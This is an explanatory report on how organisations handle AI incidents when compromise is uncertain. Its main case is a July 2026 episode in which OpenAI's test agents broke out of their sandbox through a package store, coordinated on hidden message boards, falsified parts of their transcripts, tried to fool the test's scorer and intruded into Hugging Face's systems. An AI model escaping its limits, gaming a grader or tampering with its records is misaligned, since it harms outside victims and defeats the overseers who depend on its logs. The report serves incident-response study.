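# How organisations make decisions during AI incidents when compromise of their systems is uncertain

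## What it means for an AI system's integrity to be in doubt

Incident response is the work of detecting a problem in an organisation's computer systems, limiting the damage, finding the cause and restoring service. With an AI system, responders often have to start before they know whether anyone has interfered with it. The same alarm can result from a software fault, a model working towards its goal in an unplanned way, an outside attacker or an employee. In computer security, integrity means that nobody has changed data or systems without authorisation. An AI system's integrity is in doubt when the people responsible for it cannot rule out such a change but still have to decide whether to keep it running.

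### Basic terms

An AI incident is an event that requires people to intervene because an AI system has caused or threatened harm, been attacked, or been used in an attack. Institutions define the term differently. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves it for events that lead to actual harm and calls potentially harmful ones "AI hazards". This distinction is more useful for compiling statistics afterwards than for responding, because responders rarely know in the first hour whether harm has followed. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, counts behaviour as an incident when it departs from ethical norms or safety standards further than an organisation or society will tolerate. It adds that staff often first detect such an event as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and discover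 the AI's role only when they analyse the cause.

A system is compromised when someone or something has access to it or control of it without authorisation. One of several definitions in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is close to the subject here, describing compromise as reducing the trust placed in a system. Tampering means changing a model, its data, its instructions or the systems around it without authorisation. Either can happen without the other. An intruder who only reads files has compromised a system without tampering with it. An engineer with legitimate access who secretly alters the training data has tampered with the system without breaking in.

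That engineer is an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or other person with legitimate access who misuses it. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the term more broadly to include anyone who has or ever had authorised access or inside knowledge, and it also covers harm they cause by accident.

### One alarm, four explanations

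Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, to compile reports from its internal files. A network monitor shows the agent sending files to an address that nobody on the team recognises, and the transfers may have gone on for days. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, points out that tool calls can run without a user confirming them and that their side effects can go unnoticed.

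Blocking the address stops the loss whatever its cause, but the cause remains unknown, and the first step in addressing it depends on what it is.

The agent may simply have a fault. An update might have replaced the address of the company's archive with that of an old test server. In that case, nobody has gained access, and the agent is following its configuration. The sensible first step is to restore the last working configuration and find out who runs the server.

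A model can also pursue its task by unintended means. Suppose a manager asked an agent to get a report to a client, the approved channel rejected the file as too large, and the agent sent it through a public file-transfer site. Restoring an earlier configuration would not help, because the configuration never changed, and the agent might well do the same again. The first step is to remove the tool or permission that made the transfer possible, and the next is to check the agent's other actions for similar workarounds. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points to recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, including the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

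If an outside intruder is behind the transfers, the agent may not be the only concern. The intruder might hold a stolen credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves identity to a system. The first action is then to rotate the credential (replace it and cancel the old one) and look for the same intruder on other machines, since switching off the agent alone would leave the intruder's access intact. Alternatively, the intruder might have no access but have planted instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The document or page then has to be put out of the agent's reach, with a copy kept as evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues note that attackers have so far overwhelmingly preferred phishing, credential theft and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on the model itself.

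When the suspect is an insider, discretion comes first. An engineer authorised to edit the agent's instructions might have added a line that copies contracts to a private account. A message in the team's chat channel, the natural first step in the other cases, would warn that engineer, who could then delete the records. So the first action is to copy the logs to a place the engineer cannot reach, and to tell only a small group outside the team. NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), lists human resources among those who may take part when an employee is suspected, and legal staff where a prosecution might follow.

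Acting on the wrong explanation does harm. If a team restores the configuration while an intruder still holds a working credential, the problem will only seem solved for a day or two. Secretly investigating a colleague who mistyped an address damages trust that the team will need later. The explanations can also overlap, since an intruder may exploit a fault such as an overly broad permission. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists seven candidate causes for investigators to test, from poisoned training data to the substitution of one model for another. It adds a "null hypothesis" in which a model that works exactly as built produces the harm without any attack.

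Until responders settle attribution, the judgement of who or what caused the incident, they do not know whether to write a safety report or a security report. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. Security reports need more information about the attacker.

### What can be in doubt

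An ordinary investigation might concern a few machines and accounts, but an AI system has more parts that can fail or be influenced by someone else. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, argues that responders must treat prompts, retrieval sources, tool permissions and decision authority as distinct parts of the incident, alongside models and data.

| Part in doubt | What tampering or misuse could do | Who can usually examine it |
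|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves | Plant a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | The model's developer |
| Training data | Teach the model a bias or a backdoor before release | The developer, seldom its customers |
| Standing instructions, which apply to every task | Redirect everything the agent does | The organisation that runs the agent |
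| Memory and retrieved documents | Feed the agent false facts or planted instructions | The organisation that runs the agent, though the contents keep changing |
| Credentials | Let an intruder act as the agent or as a member of staff | The organisation and its service providers |
| Network | Expose or divert traffic, including the responders' own | The organisation and its service providers |
| Logs | Hide actions or invent them | Whoever stores them |
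| People | Misuse access, or mislead the inquiry | Managers, human resources and legal staff |

Responders rely on the same credentials, network, logs and people to investigate, so doubt about them affects the investigation as well as the system under investigation.

How confidently an organisation can identify the cause of an AI system's behaviour depends partly on what evidence it can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case in which a financial advisory firm uses another company's agent. Over several weeks, the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the logs, prompts and retrieved documents but not the model. It can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured, which supports a finding of medium confidence. The model's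 provider has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. A regulator, who sees only inputs and outputs, can demonstrate the harmful pattern but not its source, and later learns that the provider has updated the model.

The case has an invented outcome, so it illustrates the paper's argument but does not test it. The underlying difficulty is still real. The organisation first harmed usually cannot reach the evidence that would best explain the harm. Methods for detecting an altered model mostly require access to its weights, and they give indications more often than proof.

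### The response cycle

NIST's Special Publication 800-61 is the standard account of incident response in the United States and for many organisations elsewhere. The third revision, by Nelson and colleagues, replaced the 2012 version in April 2025. The earlier version described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which includes learning from the incident.

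For the company with the file-sending agent, preparation means listing in advance what the agent can reach. Detection is the network alarm, and analysis is the attempt to work out which explanation is right. Containment limits further damage, for example by blocking the address or removing the agent's access. Removal gets rid of the cause, whether that is a bad setting or an intruder's account, and recovery brings the reports back into service. Learning means changing the preparations for next time.

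Revision 3 keeps these activities but arranges them under the six Functions of NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Learning sits in a category called Improvement, which feeds all six Functions continuously. Nelson and colleagues explain that the old circular model dates from a time when incidents were relatively rare and response usually took a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months and lessons have to be shared while the response is still under way. They also left out detailed instructions for each step, reasoning that such details now change too often for a single static document.

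The publication's definitions allow for some doubt. An event is anything observable that involves computing assets, and an adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. A cybersecurity incident must also jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority", or violate or threaten to violate law or security policy. Deciding whether an adverse event is an incident often takes additional analysis. An agent that misuses permissions its owner gave it does not clearly act "without lawful authority", though it may still have violated a policy if the organisation has one that covers agents.

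### Why AI systems fit the cycle badly

According to Microsoft's security blog, responders ordinarily replay a failure, trace it to a defect in the code, patch the defect, and replay the failure again to confirm that the patch works. But a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a harmful output may not recur when responders replay the failure. If a company reruns an agent's task and no files leak, the agent may still be compromised, and one clean run after a repair does not show that the repair worked. Microsoft therefore recommends a watch period after each stage of a fix, with sustained testing under varied conditions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the result of a replay can also depend on the model version, the random seed and the state of the retrieved documents, any of which may have changed since the incident.

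An AI system's harmful behaviour usually does not come from a single line of code. According to Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guidance page for its customers, such behaviour can emerge from the interaction of training data, later adjustments to the model, retrieved material and the user's own context, and an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect. Microsoft therefore advises responders to have at least one containment action that they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting for the root cause. Broader measures should follow within 24 hours, and repairs at the source over days or weeks.

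Microsoft names two more differences, both of which affect triage. Security teams traditionally classify harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but a model that gives out dangerous instructions fits none of these categories. Severity also depends heavily on context: wrong medical information, for example, matters more than a wrong answer to a trivia question.

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an "order of volatility", collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems. It starts with the working memory of the chips that run the model, which may be overwritten between requests and which current tools can hardly recover. The context window is second. This is the full text the model had when it acted, including instructions and retrieved documents, and it usually disappears with the request unless somebody logged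 it. The agent's calls to its tools, while in transit, are third, and investigators can recover them only if a capture was already running. Weights and training data come last because they persist for years. In the case of the file-sending agent, the text that would show whether it followed a planted instruction or the model made a bad decision is among the first evidence to disappear.

Many organisations choose to keep few records of what their AI systems do. Microsoft observes that the strong privacy defaults in AI products, such as minimal logging and short retention, leave investigators with less evidence of what an attacker did. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems and retention for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it does not specify fields for recording tool calls or changes to an agent's memory, and that six months may pass before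 anyone recognises a gradual compromise. Amendments have also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

Where records exist, different kinds support different conclusions. A tool log can establish what the agent submitted to a tool and what came back, while the agent's accompanying explanation records only what the agent said. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) applies this distinction to the reconstruction of agent logs. If the company asks its agent why it sent the files, it needs to check the reply against the log.

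The cycle is still useful. Microsoft holds that clear ownership, containment before investigation and early escalation apply unchanged, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun think the established forensic models need extending rather than replacing. Microsoft also slightly overstates the contrast between ordinary software and AI systems, since ordinary software sometimes fails in ways that nobody can reproduce, although with AI systems responders should expect such failures from the start.

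### Who publishes guidance, and how mature it is

Guidance specific to AI is recent. In July 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, published its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. That November, OASIS Open, the standards consortium behind the Coalition for Secure AI, announced the coalition's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025). The framework adds AI-specific steps to NIST's Functions. Under Govern, for example, an organisation decides who may deploy new weights, and under Recover it rebuilds or retrains the model from a trusted baseline and tests it before deployment.

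The AI Safety Institute's book followed in January 2026. It ranks organisations by how well they can observe and control their AI systems, and warns that those that can control a system but can't see the cause of an incident will tend to take excessive countermeasures. The institute presents this as a conceptual framework, with implementation guides still to come. In June 2026 Microsoft issued a playbook for reconstructing what happened inside its Copilot and Azure AI services, as TechInformed reported in *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. The gap is wider still for agents, for which Pustozerova and colleagues found no security reporting standard in September 2026.

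The broadest assessment is *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda for the whole field led by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND. More than 20 experts helped choose and rank its priorities. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Gekker and colleagues describe current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised. Data leaks and privacy breaches fit established procedures reasonably well. Those procedures largely don't cover attacks on a model's integrity, theft of models, manipulated inputs or incidents in which a model itself acts against its operators' intentions, and there are no clear ways to detect, attribute or repair these problems. This is specialists' judgement rather than a survey of what organisations do, but the published playbooks are consistent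 with it. Each of the six sample playbooks in the Coalition for Secure AI's framework deals with a particular kind of attack, such as poisoned training data or abuse of cloud credentials. A team that does not yet know whether it is under attack must first choose among them or decide that none applies.

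## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, as each side saw it

OpenAI and Hugging Face each faced that choice in July 2026, and until 20 July neither knew that they were dealing with the same AI incident. Models under test at OpenAI were pursuing their task by means that nobody had intended, and Hugging Face saw the same activity as an intrusion by an unknown outsider.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more persistent research model that it never meant to release, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, which had no direct internet access, and installed software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted itself. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August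 2026, agents trying to cheat on the test exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then used credentials that other people had left exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get into part of its production infrastructure.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Traces a network alert to ExploitGym and lets the run continue | |
| 4–6 July | Loses Artifactory to an outage, finds a compromise, rebuilds | |
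| 7–8 July | Resumes cyber evaluations; agents regain outside access | |
| 11–13 July | Does not know that its agents are inside Hugging Face | Suffers the intrusion over a weekend and cuts it off on Monday |
| 16 July | | Discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected | Receives the enquiry |
| 19 July | Receives a new alert and begins stopping ExploitGym | Still does not know who attacked |
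| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files | Confirms that it has already rotated two of them |
| 21–29 July | Names its models publicly and shuts them down in stages | Publishes a detailed timeline on 27 July |

### OpenAI's early warnings and the July outage

In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

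Tracing the alert to ExploitGym established where the scanning came from, but not whether the agents were still within the limits of the test. Because a test of hacking ability produces traffic that looks like hacking, the source could easily seem to explain the alert. If staff had paused the run to check whether the agents had exceeded those limits, they would have interrupted agents that had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before and that ran their own code on it two days later. OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

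Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity knocked Artifactory offline. Staff first treated this as an outage. While restoring the service they noticed unusual activity, and on the evening of 5 July they opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised user account, plug-ins that could run commands, and altered settings, which together meant that someone or something had administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they brought a rebuilt Artifactory online, having removed the shared credential from new research jobs and blocked the vulnerable paths. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

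The responders recognised a compromise within about a day but misjudged its source. Each repair closed a route that the agents had used, but none stopped the agents from looking for another. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Yet a team had seen the board in May, and responders had described it on 27 June. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists the deletion of the agents' messages among the July repairs. Somebody may therefore have deleted the messages without the people in charge of the response learning of their significance.

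The repairs held against the flaws they addressed. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed, which was evidence both that the fix worked and that something was still trying to get out. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. That afternoon they started a new message board, this time writing their messages in folder names.

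If the responders had interpreted the July evidence as the work of persistent agents, they would naturally have kept the cyber evaluations suspended or restarted them without Artifactory. More careful patching would probably not have been enough, because the agents later exploited flaws that nobody knew about. But on 6 July the damage the responders had found was in a research system, and they had blocked the specific flaw that explained it. Restarting was defensible on that evidence, and it proved harmful only because the evidence was incomplete.

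### A weekend of weak signals at Hugging Face

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday 11 July. Several layers of the company's security tooling picked up mostly faint traces of them. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, describes low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlating these signals revealed the compromise.

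Correlating the alerts did not bring in a person quickly enough. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the longer account the company released on 27 July, says the alerts never reached the right severity level during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that the system failed to alert the on-call team. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents went from running code in a single process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. The last action in its record is from 14:14 UTC that day.

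If the software had rated the combined signals as urgent on Saturday, a responder could have cut the connection before the agents copied private source code early on Monday. Calling a responder about every probe would have been impractical, because a public platform receives a lot of odd traffic and a team that investigated all of it would soon stop paying attention. Hugging Face changed its alerting so that high-severity signals reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, which may be coincidence.

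### An attacker without a name

Hugging Face worked out early that the intruder was a machine. *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, Red Sky Alliance's repost of a news story from The Register, lists the signs. The intruder repeated steps that had already succeeded, followed sophisticated moves with malformed commands, filled the logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text, and left behind keys it had used to encrypt files.

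In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said that it did not know which model had powered the attack. It named two possibilities, either a commercially hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an openly available model that had none. Both involved an attacker using a model as a tool, which left out the possibility that a laboratory was testing its own model with reduced safeguards.

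The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, citing Reuters, identifies the agency as the FBI. The report was sensible because stolen credentials, a hidden command channel and steady movement from machine to machine are typical of a criminal intrusion.

Some evidence also hinted that the intrusion came from a test. The customer datasets that the agents opened appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym, and benchmark code was scattered across the machines. This evidence justified an enquiry, and a responder who gave it more weight might have asked the few companies that run such evaluations to search their own logs. But it did not identify the attacker. Hugging Face had already observed that the attacking system seemed to be built on a framework for security research, and a criminal using the same framework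 could have left similar traces.

A wrong attribution could have had serious consequences. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

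### Rebuilding a third of the infrastructure

The benchmark code came from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to obtain a hidden string. It closely resembled rootkits, software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine, so responders could not reliably tell the two apart. According to the post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published with Hugging Face's input, responders rebuilt any system they had doubts about, which came to about a third of the company's infrastructure. They used known-good images, stored copies that they trusted to predate the intrusion.

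Treating the code as harmless debris would have saved much of that work, but it would have risked leaving a foothold, which is access an intruder keeps in order to return after being removed. The risk was real because the agents had installed a remote-control program on some of Hugging Face's machines. A slower alternative was to investigate each fragment and rebuild only where it proved malicious. Lee argues against this because an attacker that produces misleading evidence in bulk makes any reconstruction of its path unreliable. Lee co-wrote the post-mortem and tells readers to discount Lee's enthusiasm for it, but this argument does not depend on Lee being neutral.

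OpenAI knew that the intruders were taking a hacking test. With that information, Hugging Face would have understood why exercise code was on its servers, but it still could not have concluded that any particular machine was clean. Earlier contact between the companies might therefore have reduced the rebuild but would hardly have made it unnecessary. Some of the work was already complete by 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that it had rebuilt the compromised nodes.

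During its response, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from a third party's sandbox that the agents had used as a base. To find out what they had done, it matched these logs with records from its own platform. Commercial models refused to help with the analysis, so the team used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. The team recovered about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into some 6,280 clusters.

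According to noze's summary, encryption hid so much that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they reproduced the agents' encryption key. A company that rotated only the credentials from the first search would have left the rest usable. By 16 July, Hugging Face had rotated the credentials it knew about and started a wider precautionary rotation, so it did not depend on the first count being complete.

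### From worried customer to source of the attack

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. It asked as a customer, and any large customer would have done the same.

Some people at OpenAI had reason to wonder whether its own agents were involved. Hugging Face had described an autonomous agent system that moved through its clusters over a weekend. Two weekends before that description, OpenAI had been cleaning up after agents that had taken over one of its own services, and it had then restarted the same kind of test. If someone had connected these facts, the next step would have been to search OpenAI's network records for traffic to Hugging Face. Finding that traffic on 17 July would have brought the discovery forward by three days and given OpenAI grounds to stop ExploitGym before the agents broke into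 more of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July.

OpenAI had reasons not to connect the intrusion with its own agents. The public disclosure did not identify a source, OpenAI believed that it had repaired Artifactory, and many groups can run AI agents. OpenAI had no indication at the time that its sandboxed agents had reached Hugging Face. It made its enquiry on the assumption that it might be a victim, and a reply about customer data could not correct that assumption.

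At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the identities that Artifactory used. Responders later linked the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took control of a machine underlying their test environment. Halting all cyber evaluations immediately would have come before both events, but it would also have stopped valuable work because of an alert that did not yet point to any evaluation. After 5 July, however, staff had recent precedent to suspect one.

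In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers that the models had started. At this point, OpenAI was still responding to an intrusion by its own agents into its own systems.

The link to Hugging Face emerged from a routine courtesy notification. The agents had stored files in an account on another company's service, and OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in the copies OpenAI had preserved. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could rotate the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them during its own incident.

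The credential match suggested a shared incident but did not prove one. The agents had picked up many of their credentials from public pages, where another attacker could also have found them, and OpenAI's report says only that the match made a shared incident possible. Coincidence became unlikely because Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside storage account that appeared in both investigations. Neither company's findings meant much until the two compared them. If OpenAI had sent the credentials as a bare list for cancellation, or Hugging Face had cancelled them without comment, the two investigations could have stayed separate for longer.

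### Shutting down the models in stages

Once OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked another company, it widened the containment. On 20 July it stopped all ExploitGym runs, blocked outbound network access for jobs in that research environment, and disconnected the environment from Artifactory. It re-imaged the machines that it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the entire affected cluster. In its public statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) accepted that the new controls would slow its research.

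OpenAI took longer to shut down the models. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and OpenAI locked down those models' weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (the running of a trained model) for the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

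If all the family's work had ended by 23 July, there should have been nothing left to stop two days later. The word "reported" may explain the discrepancy, since staff could have said the work was over before further checks found more. A public update on 28 July stated that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the prototype. That may have been true of the prototype, but a related checkpoint was still running. Shutting down a model evidently requires an inventory of its copies and descendants, and OpenAI was still completing its inventory nine days after the credential match.

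The order of the steps suggests how OpenAI's view of the incident changed. Its first measures dealt with a test and the network around it, and later ones dealt with the models. If OpenAI had regarded the research model as the main hazard on 20 July, it could have locked the weights that day. Its later review of the model's training supports the view that the model was the main hazard, since training had rewarded it for probing its surroundings when the proper tools failed. But OpenAI reached this finding by examining the models' recorded reasoning and actions afterwards, which would have taken longer than an afternoon.

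Containing one model would not have been enough either. On 19 July a different internal model, from the family of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. This material endangered the network whichever model found it. OpenAI needed to contain both the models and the environment, and the choice on 20 July was about which to contain first.

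### Where the accounts disagree

The length of the intrusion depends on where one starts counting. Hugging Face's record runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, about four and a half days, but it begins with activity on other companies' systems. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face itself. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, also gives roughly four and a half days for the whole campaign, and notes that it started inside an OpenAI evaluation and that some of the activity ended inside Hugging Face's production systems. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) instead reports that an agent was in the system for two and a half days before it carried out the 17,600 actions. This contradicts the daily counts in noze's summary, which show actions on all five days: 3,779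 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

Those counts also conflict with The Register's summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which describes two days of reconnaissance, then a quiet day and a final day of intense activity. The quiet day was in fact the second, and the busiest was the third. The difference matters to responders because a lull before the main attack gives them time to act that a lull in the middle of it does not.

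Sources also differ on when Hugging Face contained the intrusion and when OpenAI first contacted the company. Tech Trenches dates containment to 16 July, but that is the date of the public disclosure, and the record of actions stops on 13 July. Willison places OpenAI's first enquiry on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. According to The Register, Reuters reported that the companies began talks on or around 20 July. OpenAI said that the Reuters story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. The Reuters date is compatible with the earlier ones if the first contact was the customer enquiry and the talks about responsibility came later.

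OpenAI and Hugging Face at first gave different accounts of how the agents got in. OpenAI spoke of stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The Record called these materially different paths. Each company had described the part it could see, and the later technical reports reconcile the two accounts. Agents used exposed credentials to upload datasets that exploited flaws in the software that processed them.

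Two further disagreements concern what the agents were after and whether their records are reliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of examining the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI had both described a hunt for the test's solutions. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to reject them as illegitimate.

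They also found that, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts, for example by making one command appear in place of another. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but a responder who relies on transcripts would still want to know which records the agents could alter.

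The outside review covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and explicitly excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The main public source for what OpenAI's staff knew on a given day is therefore OpenAI itself. Its account is not independent, but it is more believable because it includes details that reflect badly on the company, such as the decision of 27 June.

### Activity from May

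In September 2026, the Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story, reported that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller had found traces of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face from as early as 13 May. According to the story, the agents took over two user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to the company's servers, apparently to map or test its network. The researchers who reviewed the evidence stressed that they saw no sign of an actual breach at that stage.

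OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings. Its August report describes an agent using an exposed credential that day to look for a missing file. It also describes agents on 26 May using exposed credentials to create repositories on Hugging Face and relay internet traffic through it. OpenAI had no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July intrusion. The researchers thought the probing they had found went beyond what the report described.

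Wiedermann-Moeller believes OpenAI could have prevented the July intrusion by catching the behaviour in May. That is plausible, but it assumes someone would have acted on the discovery. OpenAI staff did notice agents using the message board and reaching the internet in May. On 11 June, according to Willison's timeline, the company began training a new and highly persistent model with access to the same Artifactory, where the earlier agents' messages were still readable.

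## How suspected compromise changes what people decide

On 4 July 2026, OpenAI's staff mistook a compromise for an ordinary outage, so suspicion of an attack played no part in their first decisions. People who do suspect interference decide differently, but not necessarily better. Most of the evidence comes from government crisis exercises, a large wargame about nuclear command systems, and experiments with military operators. This evidence applies to AI incidents at companies largely by analogy, though most of the participants also had to act before they knew what was wrong.

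### How suspicion differs from uncertainty

A responder can be uncertain about a strange log entry without suspecting anybody. *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) draws on research from psychology, marketing, neuroscience and other fields to define suspicion as uncertainty, extra mental effort (such as thinking up other explanations for something that doesn't fit) and a sense that someone may intend harm, all occurring together. An engineer who is unsure whether an agent's settings are wrong becomes suspicious if they also think someone may have changed the settings on purpose and start working out who could have done it.

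The extra effort that comes with suspicion might turn up the right explanation, but it also takes time and attention away from other work. Bobko and colleagues concluded that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it. Their paper is a review of earlier research, with propositions for others to test.

*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) describes several such tests for the US Air Force. In one, 31 participants watched videos of students explaining their scores, without knowing which students had cheated. Participants grew more suspicious after discussing the videos, particularly when the researchers had planted a group member who voiced suspicion. The effects were large, but the sample was small, and the finding is about how suspicious participants were, not whether they were right. If the same happens on an incident call, one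 colleague who voices suspicion could make everyone more suspicious without adding any evidence.

In another experiment in the same programme, with 370 participants, suspicion rose, levelled off and then fell. The researcher, Khazon, had expected it to fade because being suspicious is mentally demanding. The result is preliminary, but if it holds, a team can't count on staying as alert on the fifth day of an incident as it was on the first.

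### Four failures and their visible signs

Suspicion can distort a decision in at least four ways. A colleague outside the investigation may notice signs of this distortion sooner than the investigators do.

| Failure | Visible sign | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | People keep asking for information or debating what to call the event, while nobody takes an easily reversible protective step | An experiment with individual operators; exercises with groups of officials |
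| Overreaction | The response grows more drastic, or people give up safeguards, although nothing new has come to light | Exercises, for aggressive responses; a wargame experiment found mostly restraint, but some teams gave up control |
| Fixing on one culprit | Every option under discussion assumes the same culprit, and nobody can say what evidence would rule that culprit out | Exercises show what is at stake; no experiment here tests whether people settle too early |
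| Ignoring sound instruments | Staff dismiss a reading without a specific reason to doubt the instrument that produced it | Mainly theory; the operator experiment found the opposite mistake more often |

These signs are inferences from the research and have not been tested as a checklist. Each can also accompany a good decision. For example, a team may ask for more information because it needs it.

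### Delay

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), 32 air force officers operated an unmanned ground vehicle in eight simulated missions. An automated "sentinel" was meant to warn them about cyberattacks, but it sometimes missed an attack or raised a false alarm.

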